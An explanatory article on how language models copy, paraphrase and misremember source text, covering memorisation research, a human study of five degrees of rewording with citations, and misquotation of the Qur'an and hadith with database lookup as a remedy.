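# When language models should copy a source word for word and when they should rewrite it

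## How language models copy, reword and recall text

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft prose, and much of this work starts from something another person has written. Verbatim deference means giving the source's exact words instead of the model's own wording. Regeneration means producing a text anew, piece by piece, even when a source for it exists.

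In Shakespeare's first sonnet, the speaker scolds a handsome young man for refusing to have children. The fifth line reads "But thou, contracted to thine own bright eyes". A paraphrase might be "you are engaged to be married to your own good looks", which loses the metre but helps a reader who does not know that "contracted" could mean betrothed. Unlike quoting or paraphrasing the text, recalling it from memory can produce a convincing line that is not in the poem. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the output of a model after researchers had tried to make it forget the sonnet. Prompted with the opening lines, with one word altered, the model produced the fourth line correctly and continued with "But you, whose beauty is for aye the same", which scans and sounds Elizabethan but is not in the sonnet. Because the researchers had damaged the model's memory on purpose, the example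 illustrates what such an error looks like but not how often ordinary models make one.

### Writing one token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from only the most probable tokens.

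This procedure has no separate step for quotation. When a chatbot quotes a sentence, it normally generates the words again, along with the quotation marks, token by token like the surrounding text, unless its developers have added software that pastes in the source.

For a passage of $L$ tokens to come out exact, every token has to be right. The probability is a product, in which $x$ is the prompt and each token depends on the ones before it:

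$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The chance of copying a passage exactly is the product of the chances of getting each token right, so it falls as the passage gets longer. If each token is right with probability 0.999, a passage of 40 tokens (a fairly long sentence) comes out exact about 96% of the time, since $0.999^{40}\approx 0.96$. A passage of 400 tokens comes out exact only about 67% of the time. To get the longer passage right 99 times in 100, a model would need an error rate of about one token in 40,000.

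This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that tokens are independent and equally likely to be wrong. In a real model, each token depends on those already written, so an early error changes the context for every later token. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the strength of the dependence between parts of a text to derive how fast such errors accumulate. The risk also varies from token to token. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found that models score most correctly copied tokens well above the alternatives, and that errors cluster where the gap is small. In those places, the model substitutes a plausible wrong token or continues past the end of the passage. The percentages above therefore illustrate the effect of length and do not predict any particular model's accuracy.

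*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) computes the product for a real passage, from *The Great Gatsby*, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. Given the preceding text, the model writes the exact continuation about one time in seven when sampled. The exact text and two near-misses together account for about 36% of the probability. Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step, always produces a near-miss, even though the model can often reproduce the passage exactly.

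### Copying from the prompt

A language model can reproduce exact wording from its prompt or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Copying from the prompt relies on attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier text when it predicts the next token. Many small units called heads carry out attention, and some of them specialise in copying.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes the basic circuit. If a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token information about the token before it. The second uses this information to find an earlier token that came right after a copy of the current one, and raises that token's probability. If the sonnet is in the prompt and the model has just written "thine own bright",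 the circuit finds the "eyes" that followed "bright" in the sonnet and makes "eyes" more likely to come next.

Language models have many chances to learn copying from ordinary text, which often repeats itself. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in a widely used training corpus have already appeared earlier in the same stretch of 4,000 tokens. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, a 2024 paper, reports that only about 5% of the attention heads in each model it covers are "retrieval heads", which copy requested tokens from a long prompt.

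Matching on local context works less well when a phrase repeats, because there are several places to continue from. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings that fitted easily within their prompts. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the worse all three models copied. Prose is seldom this repetitive, but refrains and contract boilerplate come closer than most writing.

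Language models have a separate mechanism for rewording text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified two kinds of copying head in four open models: token heads, which copy the next token, and concept heads, which carry over the meaning of a whole word and are needed for translation and synonym tasks. They then switched off the 32 strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The output began "I have reread my comments on his lines", which keeps the main sense but drops "not without pleasure" and changes "to" to "on". The two kinds of head were less cleanly separated in Pythia, one of the four models, but the result is still good evidence that a model can preserve a source's meaning while losing its wording, and that the new sentence may show no sign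 of the change.

### Recall from the weights

In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no document supplied. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first places documents in the prompt. The model can then copy from them, but it can still draw on its memory. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified one attention head that favours the memorised answer and another that favours the answer in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening either head changed how often the model gave each answer.

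How much text a model can recite without the source in its prompt depends heavily on what was in its training data and how often it appeared there. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that add chosen passages to the training data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took partly trained versions (checkpoints) of the open Pythia models and continued training from each one twice, once with the ordinary data and once with new passages inserted. They then measured the longest stretch that the model trained with the new passages could reproduce exactly.

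Even at its peak, a 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled only about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once. Many passages that seemed to have been memorised after one exposure turned out to follow a template, continue an obvious series, or appear elsewhere in the corpus with different punctuation. Later checkpoints, which are better models of language generally, memorised longer stretches than earlier ones. Models mostly memorised passages in normal English better than the same tokens in shuffled order.

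That last result suggests that a model partly rebuilds a text when it recites it. Huang and colleagues found that the twin model, which had not been trained on the memorised passages, also correctly predicted about a quarter of their tokens. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the word "thank" after "perfectly normal" depends on the name Dursley earlier in the sentence, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". The model recalls some words from the passage and predicts the rest from its general knowledge of language. This would explain why misremembered quotations read so smoothly, since the model can still produce plausible words where it doesn't remember the original. The experiments covered one family of fairly small models, so the exact lengths may not apply to today's largest systems.

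In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the same kind of test. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted passages up to 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the corpus. The larger model needed fewer copies. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Traces also appeared with fewer copies than recitation required. For passages from Wikipedia, four copies were enough to make the 8-billion-parameter model assign the text a measurably higher probability, but exact reproduction began to show only at 16.

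*Hubble* also reports on models trained on many different paraphrases of invented biographies instead of identical copies. When each biography appeared many times, the larger of these models was better at supplying a personal detail from the name alone than the model trained on exact duplicates. A model can therefore learn a fact well without learning a fixed wording for it.

On this evidence, the texts that a model can recite are the ones that many people have already reproduced. Reciting a passage also doesn't prove that the model trained on the original book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes this point about the "careless people" line from *The Great Gatsby*, which blogs and essays across the web have repeated. An obscure report or last week's news article has not been copied as widely, so a quotation that a model gives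 from one from memory deserves suspicion.

### Quotation, paraphrase, citation and attribution

A quotation presents words as exactly those of the source. A paraphrase gives the same content in other words. A citation points to a source, and attribution means that the source actually supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for attribution, which a statement s passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage.

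Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates.

An answer can easily get some of the four right and others wrong. Suppose an answer quotes the paragraph's phrase "debut solo album" exactly but gives a false citation, crediting it to a biography that does not exist. Another answer links to the right article but misquotes it as calling the album Harrison's "first solo record". The link works and the article supports the claim, so deleting the quotation marks would leave a fair paraphrase. In a worse case, an answer quotes "released in November 1968" correctly and links correctly, but the attribution fails because the answer offers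 this as proof that Harrison had left the Beatles by then.

A statement can pass the test and still be false. If the article had Harrison's birth year wrong, a statement that repeated the error would pass, whether it reworded the article or copied it exactly. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### Training a model to prefer one answer

Developers can make a model copy more, or less, by training it further on pairs of answers. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For any answer $y$, let $g(y)$ measure how far training has raised its probability:

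$$g(y)=\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,g(y_w)-\beta\,g(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

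Suppose the prompt asks for the fifth line of the sonnet. The preferred answer is Shakespeare's line and the rejected one is the imitation. At the start, the model and its reference assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the true line and halves that of the imitation, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket becomes $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)\approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

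The formula rewards only the gap between the answers, so the loss can fall even while the true line becomes less probable, provided the imitation's probability falls faster. The formula also has no term for accuracy or for copying, so whoever chooses the pairs decides what the model learns. The same loss trains the model to copy more when the copied answer is preferred and to reword when the two answers are swapped.

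### What to ask before copying

Whether a model should copy a source depends first on how much the wording matters. The wording is most of the point of a sonnet, but a bus timetable can be reworded as long as the times stay the same. The decision also depends on whether the source is good enough to follow word for word and whether the reader can check the result. A reader who has the source can check an exact quotation in seconds with a text search, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the passage and making a judgement. If the model answers from memory without a citation, the reader has no source to open. Finally, the model must be allowed to reproduce the text. Anyone may print a Shakespeare sonnet in full, but copyright can forbid printing a living poet's.

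## A human evaluation of five degrees of rewording

Most answers that draw on a source fall somewhere between copying it and rewriting it freely. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, asked people to rate answers at five points along this range, and timed them as they checked each sentence against its source. The range runs from extractive answers, which consist of passages from the sources, like a search engine's results page, to abstractive answers, in which a chatbot combines information in its own words, often without naming a source. Teneva (2023), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis*, had already proposed comparing language models along such a line. Worledge et al. defined the points in between and tested all five on the same questions.

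### Five kinds of answer

The definitions depend on what follows logically from the source, because counting shared words can mislead. Deleting "not" from a sentence keeps nearly all of its words but reverses its meaning.

Suppose someone asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. One web page contains the words "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)", and another describes Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, as the largest moon in the solar system. The five kinds of answer might look like this:

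| Kind of answer | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Every word comes from a source. | The two passages, each with a link |
| Quoted | The claims are in quotation marks, word for word and true to their context, with a few linking words. | According to one page, "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". |
| Paraphrased | Each sentence gives the same information as the quotations it cites, with nothing added or removed. | Ganymede measures 3,270 miles (5,268 km) across. |
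| Entailed | Each sentence follows from the quotations it cites. It may omit details and draw conclusions, but it adds no new claims. | Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km across. |
| Abstractive | Only the claims with citations have to follow from a source. | Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km across, and Galileo discovered it in 1610. |

Formally, a paraphrase and its quotations imply each other, while an entailed sentence only has to follow from its quotations. The entailed example needs both pages, since a moon of Jupiter that is the largest in the solar system must also be Jupiter's largest. The date in the abstractive example is correct, but neither page contains it.

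### How the comparison worked

The 480 questions were of four kinds: real Google searches, similar searches with "Explain to a third-grader:" in front, questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and medical questions from consumers. For the two kinds based on searches, the researchers collected text from the top 50 Google results and kept the ten most relevant passages. The Wikipedia and medical questions came with source passages.

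GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quotations. GPT-4 then wrote paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions of the quoted answer without seeing the source passages again. This kept the content comparable, but the rewrites also inherited the quoted answer's gaps. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, GPT-4 quoted a sentence that began "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never gave the actress's name. The abstractive rewrite, which could draw on the model's memory, named Elaine Stritch. Another source passage also named her, so an ordinary RAG system that rewrites directly from the passages could have found her name there.

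Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and a Google tool called Vertex then searched for passages to support each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini app as it worked in August and September 2024, with the citations from its "Double-check response" button.

Thirty-one annotators recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied five measures. They rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3. They also judged citation precision (the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence) and citation coverage (the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their cited sources). The fifth measure, time to verify, is how long an annotator took to decide whether a sentence was covered. Because people read at different speeds, the researchers divided each time by the same annotator's average for quoted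 sentences.

### How useful the answers seemed

Fluency and perceived utility both rose as the answers moved away from the wording of their sources. Worledge and colleagues report that utility rose by "over 200%" between the extractive answers and the ones GPT-4 wrote without sources. This cannot be a simple comparison of average ratings, because the largest possible rise on a scale from 1 to 3 is exactly 200%. They do not explain the calculation, but they may have first subtracted the minimum rating of 1. A rise from 1.6 to 2.8 would then count as 200%, although the average itself would have risen by only 75%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the researchers saw the same trend in a pilot where they rated answers to 80 questions themselves.

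The rating instructions also put extractive answers at a disadvantage. An answer earned the top mark if it was concise and seemed satisfying, and the lowest if it had too many irrelevant details. The extractive answers averaged 236 words, while the quoted ones averaged 57.

About three quarters of the quoted answers in the sample that the researchers examined for failures had received the top mark for utility, which is better than the headline figure suggests. When a quoted answer missed the top mark, its entailed version got it 89.6% of the time and its paraphrased version 65.4% of the time. Some of this improvement is probably chance, because an answer that one annotator rated harshly is likely to do better on a second rating.

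Perceived utility also doesn't measure accuracy, since nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Gemini, for example, wrote that a director born in 1956 was born earlier than one born in 1937. An annotator reading for style and relevance could easily have missed that error.

### How well the sources supported the answers

Citation precision was between 95% and 100% for the five kinds of answer that the researchers built themselves, so rewording did little damage to individual citations. Coverage fell further. The table pools the sentences from all four kinds of question:

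| Kind of answer | Average length in words | Citations per cited sentence | Citation coverage | Uncovered sentences with no citation at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 68% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 29% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 20% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 68% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 84% |

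Coverage across the four kinds of question averaged 43.4% for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards and 15.0% for Gemini. An earlier audit of several AI search engines found 51.5%. Gemini gave each sentence at most one citation and left most sentences without any, so its score partly reflects the design of one feature in 2024 and is weak evidence about the product today.

The last column of the table matters because a sentence with no citation is easier to spot than one whose citation supports only part of it. In the entailed answers, two thirds of the uncovered sentences had a citation that supported part of the sentence, and a reader has to open the source to find out which part.

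Adding citations after writing sometimes works better than citing during writing, despite the results for GPT-4 and Gemini. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also reports that evidence was less faithful when software picked the passage most similar to a finished sentence than with the other methods compared. But *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) reports better coverage with citations added afterwards on ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. A RAG system reached 62% that way and 34% when it cited as it wrote.

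The order of the steps may matter less than where the sentences came from. In the Stanford study, GPT-4 also chose the citations for the paraphrased and entailed answers after writing them, but it had written those answers from a handful of quotations and only had to match each sentence to the right quotations. Vertex had to find support for sentences that GPT-4 had written from memory, and it often cited sources that only shared vocabulary with them. For an answer about plain English, it cited a style guide from the International Organization for Standardization that discusses clear language in the organisation's own documents.

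Depending on sources also made systems more likely to decline to answer. On 300 of the search-based questions, the source-based systems declined 44 times, mostly because the search had found nothing suitable, while GPT-4 with citations added later declined 4 times. The source-based systems always answered when the dataset supplied good passages.

### Time to verify

Annotators checked quoted sentences fastest. Paraphrases of the same content took over 40% longer to check, and GPT-4 sentences with citations added afterward took up to three times as long. Part of that increase comes from having more citations to read, but Gemini's sentences had only one each and still took longer than those in the researchers' own answers. Time spent puzzling over errors does not explain the pattern, since it also held among sentences fully covered by their citations.

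These times depend on the annotators' guidelines, which told them to trust that every quotation was word for word and to check only whether it was out of context. That trust was reasonable because software had matched the quotations to the source passages. A reader of an ordinary chatbot has no such assurance and would have to check the wording too.

Quotation's advantage also shrinks when someone checks an entire answer, because entailed answers are much shorter than quoted ones. Among answers with a citation on every sentence, the entailed and abstractive ones took about as long to check as the quoted ones, or somewhat longer. Paraphrased answers were still slow to check, since they are as long as quoted ones and harder to match to the source. Quotation therefore helps most when a reader wants to check one particular claim, such as a dose or a date.

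Worledge and colleagues measured how fast people checked, but not whether the faster checks were also more accurate. *HoT* (2025) measured both by having 63 students judge whether models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some of the students saw the answers with key facts highlighted. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47, but it also made the students more trusting. They recognised 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%, but only 55% of the wrong ones instead of 72%. Quotation marks might also make readers too trusting, although the highlights marked facts from the question rather than quotations from a source, and results varied widely between students.

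### Where quotation falls short

One multi-step question was whether the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* have directors from the same country. The quoted answer gives four statements, including that Enrique Dawi "was an Argentine film director" and that Reg Traviss "is a British film director". It doesn't include the conclusion that the directors come from different countries, because no source contains it. Just over half of the multi-step quoted answers that missed the top mark for utility had the same problem.

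Paraphrasing made this answer worse. In the new version, Dawi contributed to Argentine cinema and Traviss worked in the British film industry. People can work in a country's film industry without coming from that country, so the paraphrase lost the directors' nationalities, which the question depends on. It reads smoothly but doesn't give the same information, as a paraphrase is supposed to. The entailed version gives the answer "No" and each director's nationality.

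However, a system that draws conclusions can make errors that a system that only quotes cannot. Another entailed answer, about whether two places are in the same country, contradicts itself by beginning "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country".

Verbosity was the main complaint about the medical answers and appeared in 80% of the quoted ones that missed the top mark. Asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 strung together nine quotations, several of them about how to prick a finger and use a test strip. The entailed version is four sentences long, and its advice is to check as often as the patient's doctor recommends. But it omits the statement that a patient may need to check "throughout the day", the closest the sources come to a direct answer. The definition of an entailed answer allows this because it forbids adding information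 but not leaving it out. Citation coverage would not reveal the omission, since it measures support only for the sentences that remain.

Style was the most common problem in the answers for third-graders, affecting 72% of the quoted answers that fell short. A quoted explanation of the Episcopal Church uses "bicameral" and "synodical", which few eight-year-olds know. The entailed version clearly improves on this by comparing the church to a big team, but it also says that the members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", citing a sentence about shared authority. People can share authority and still disagree, so the source does not support this claim.

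### Exact words in the wrong context

Annotators flagged 16 of the 1,383 citations sampled from quoted answers as faulty. The researchers overruled them on 13, and in the other 3 the quotation was out of context. In the entailed answers, 23 of 998 citations were faulty, most often because the new sentence was more specific than its source.

In one of the three out-of-context quotations, GPT-4 answered a question about property rights in India by quoting "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a study-help website. On that page, the sentence is one of several statements in a multiple-choice question, and students have to decide which are correct. This one is true, but the page doesn't present it as fact, and an equally exact quotation from the list could have been false.

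The researchers' guidelines for annotators include a subtler case. A Wikipedia article lists the industrial uses of lithium, including glass, grease and batteries, and continues, "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". The quoted answer places that sentence straight after one about isolating lithium by electrolysis, so "these uses" appears to refer to electrolysis. Software that compares the quotation with the article would miss this change in meaning because the words match exactly.

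The same problem occurs in automatic summaries. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) sorts the ways copied sentences can mislead into five types. In two of them, a word or phrase such as "she" or "these uses" refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. In two more, the links between copied sentences are wrong or incomplete. The fifth covers other misleading information. One answer quoted in the Stanford study, to a question about the fourth member of Destiny's Child, begins "I never left Destiny's Child" and continues in the first person without naming the speaker, LaTavia Roberson, so the reader can't tell who "I" is.

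Adding a little more of the source would fix most of these errors. The lithium quotation needs the sentence before it, and the interview needs the speaker's name. The annotators could catch such errors because they saw each quotation highlighted in a longer passage, but a reader who sees only the quotation cannot.

Like Rashkin and colleagues, the Stanford researchers did not assess the quality of the sources. They assumed that pages from Google's results were reasonably trustworthy and up to date.

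### Matching the answer to the task

Worledge and colleagues recommend different kinds of answer for three situations. When the stakes are high and the information already exists in a suitable form, they suggest extractive or quoted answers, for example to help a lawyer find documents or a doctor read a patient's history. When the stakes are low and the material needs reworking, as in brainstorming or creative writing, they suggest abstractive answers. The hardest situation combines high stakes with a need to rewrite, as when a patient wants a medical record in plain language. Here they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers, checked by an expert.

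These recommendations are sensible, but the researchers inferred them from the ratings and a survey of 200 people, and did not test them on lawyers or doctors. Survey respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they wanted to know where an answer came from.

The study's results give little reason to choose a paraphrased answer. Paraphrasing increased checking time without shortening the text, and it left perceived utility unchanged on the medical and multi-step questions. It helped on the questions for third-graders, where vocabulary was the problem, but an entailed answer can also simplify vocabulary, and it is shorter with only slightly lower coverage. Paraphrasing makes most sense where an omission would be dangerous, as in a plain-language version of a consent form.

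Later work broadly supports copying for high-stakes documents that are already well written. *SafeLLM* (2026) compares ways of answering questions from guidelines and organisational procedures. Asking the model to select line numbers, so that software can show the original text, worked best on documents written as protocols. Other strategies had advantages in wordier documents. When prompts stressed safety, the model's selections were more precise but left out relevant material. Copying therefore preserves the original wording but doesn't ensure that the model selects everything relevant.

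Few researchers have followed up the comparison directly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found very few studies that present evidence as quotations, and none from before 2024. In the closest recent test, the model writes each claim in its own words and attaches an exact quotation as evidence, a combination that Worledge and colleagues did not include. This could suit the hardest of their three situations, since the reader gets a readable sentence along with the source's wording.

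In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models for answers of this kind to 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, with clinical guidelines as the sources. Eleven models attached an exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims. However, the quotations fully supported only 34% to 79% of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims and full support for 37.1%. In one answer, it advised taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but did not mention when to start.

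These percentages are not comparable with the Stanford coverage figures, because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted only what the quotation itself established, while Worledge and colleagues let annotators use the whole source passage. Another language model judged the support and agreed closely with two human raters on a sample of 70 cases. Long sentences had the least support. Claude Sonnet 5's quotations fully supported 69% of its claims under 25 words and 25% of those with 35 words or more. Usually, the model had read the missing evidence but had not quoted it. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

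## Scripture, where the wording may not change

Scripture leaves less room for rewording than the guidelines quoted in the medical answers, where a careful paraphrase would often have supported the claim just as well. Muslims regard the Arabic text of the Qur'an as the word of God, so a paraphrase of a verse is not the verse itself. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Many Christians and Jews memorise and quote the Bible word for word, often in translation. In all three cases, it is an error to present a fluent near match as a quotation.

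Changing even one vowel can change what a verse means. Arabic marks short vowels with small signs called diacritics. In chapter 35, verse 28 of the Qur'an, people with knowledge fear God. Swapping the vowel endings of two words would reverse the meaning, so that God fears those people.

### Four kinds of error

The smallest error is to change a word or the word order, which is easy to do with the Qur'an because many of its verses resemble each other. Verses 6:151 and 17:31 both forbid parents to kill their children because of poverty. In the first, God promises to provide "for you and them", and in the second "for them and you". Commentators explain that the first addresses parents who are already poor, while the second addresses those who fear becoming poor. A model that swaps the two phrases misquotes both verses, even though the Arabic is still good.

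*A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) reports that 1,030 of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. The phrase "O you who believe" alone opens 88 of them. Such overlap makes errors hard to correct automatically. *Muslim* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, notes that one wrong word can turn a verse into an exact match for a different verse. When an opening fits several verses, the assistant, instead of guessing, asks the user to continue reciting.

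Some models have also supported their answers about inheritance law with verses that do not exist, according to earlier research that Ziani (2026) cites in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*.

In other cases the words are genuine but the attribution is wrong. In one of Ziani's examples, the model credited the prophet Hud with a prayer asking God to judge between the speaker and his people, but in verse 7:89 the prayer belongs to the story of Shu'ayb. A second model, which Ziani had trained to detect such errors, accepted the answer. Checking the prayer's wording against the Qur'an would not have caught the mistake either.

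*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that chatbots often introduced a hadith with "The Prophet said" and no source, or named a collection such as *Sahih al-Bukhari* without the hadith's number. These omissions were much more common than fabrication. *Sahih al-Bukhari* contains thousands of hadith, so its name alone does little to help a reader check the wording.

### Counting misquotations

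*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. The organisers put 251 questions about Islam to six models and asked for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Specialists marked every quotation in the roughly 1,500 answers as correct or incorrect, and supplied the right text where they could identify it.

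| Model | Verses quoted | Correct verses | Hadith quoted | Correct hadith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

All six models did worse on hadith than on the Qur'an. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the hadith collections being larger and more varied, which fits the evidence that models recite text more accurately when it appears more often in their training data. Llama 3.1 quoted 564 hadith and got three right. These models were small even for 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's largest systems. The scoring was also strict. A single error made a quotation incorrect. So did leaving out part of a verse, which human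 writers often do.

Retrieval raised the Gemma model's accuracy on verses from 65% to 82%. But the model also quoted three times as many verses with retrieval, so the total number of incorrect verses in its answers rose from about 190 to about 290.

The competition had three tasks on these answers. The first was to find the quotations. The best system scored 90.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed text and false alarms, while a system that found no quotations would have scored 36.2%. The second task was to judge whether each quotation was correct. The best system was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for calling every quotation correct.

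The third task was to correct the misquotations. The best system scored 68.2%, barely more than the 67.5% it would have scored by declaring every misquotation impossible to correct. The specialists could find no verse or hadith to replace about two thirds of the misquotations in the test, so most of the errors were closer to inventions than to slips of a word. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that it is better to prevent misquotations while the model writes than to repair them afterwards.

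Another option is to withhold a verdict on a quotation when several models give conflicting answers about it, a step that Rushdi, Khan and Akengin add to the second task in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*.

The 2025 annotators did not check chapter, verse or hadith numbers, so a genuine verse with the wrong number counted as correct. In the 2026 edition, which Magdy (2026) announced in *Call for Participation*, systems must judge the claimed source and the chain of narrators separately from the quoted words.

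### Fetching the verse from a database

A system can avoid most of these errors by looking up the verse in a trusted copy of the text. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe an Arabic and English assistant from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that works this way. When a user asks "What does verse 2:255 say?", it goes through five steps:

1. A language model sorts the question into one of nine types, such as Qur'an retrieval, legal rulings or prayer times. If the model is unsure or its output is malformed, software compares the question with stored examples.
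2. A second classifier decides whether the user wants a specific verse, a whole chapter, a statistic or an interpretation.
3. A parser turns the request into a chapter number and a verse number. It also accepts forms such as "Al-Baqarah 255" and "last 3 verses of Al-Baqarah", and it tolerates misspelled chapter names.
4. The software checks that the verse exists and reads its text from a database, which holds the Arabic with full diacritics and an English translation.
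5. The software formats the result and adds a link to the verse on a public website.

The fourth step copies the verse, and no language model composes its words, so the errors that build up in token-by-token writing cannot occur there. The earlier steps can still go wrong. The first classifier chose the right type for 90.1% of about 700 real questions, and a parser error would produce an exact copy of the wrong verse.

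For requests for whole chapters or statistics, a language model instead writes a database query, and the database returns the text or the count. A language model may then format shorter results, which gives it another chance to change a word. In tests on real users' questions, the queries returned the right result for all 62 requests for verses and, when the prompt included five worked examples, for 70 of the 74 counting questions.

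For questions about meaning and law, the system retrieves relevant documents, and a language model writes an explanation or ruling that cites them. The model can call the verse lookup to get the exact text while writing. Because the model still writes the answer around that text, any quotation in the finished answer needs to be checked, unlike a verse returned by direct lookup.

Hadith have weaker protection. Fanar-Sadiq retrieves them as documents for the model to draw on, and Abbas and colleagues list stronger checks on hadith quotations as future work. Yet every model in IslamicEval got a larger share of its hadith wrong than of its verses. Fanar-Sadiq's method for supplications could protect hadith better. A language model picks, by number, the occasions that fit the question, and the software prints the stored prayers unchanged with their sources.

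On IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions with short reference answers, Fanar-Sadiq scored 65.4%. The underlying Fanar model scored 48.2% on its own, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.6% without search or other tools. Another language model graded the answers against the references, so the scores measure correct content rather than exact quotation. The 62 database requests are better evidence about copying, but they are a small sample.

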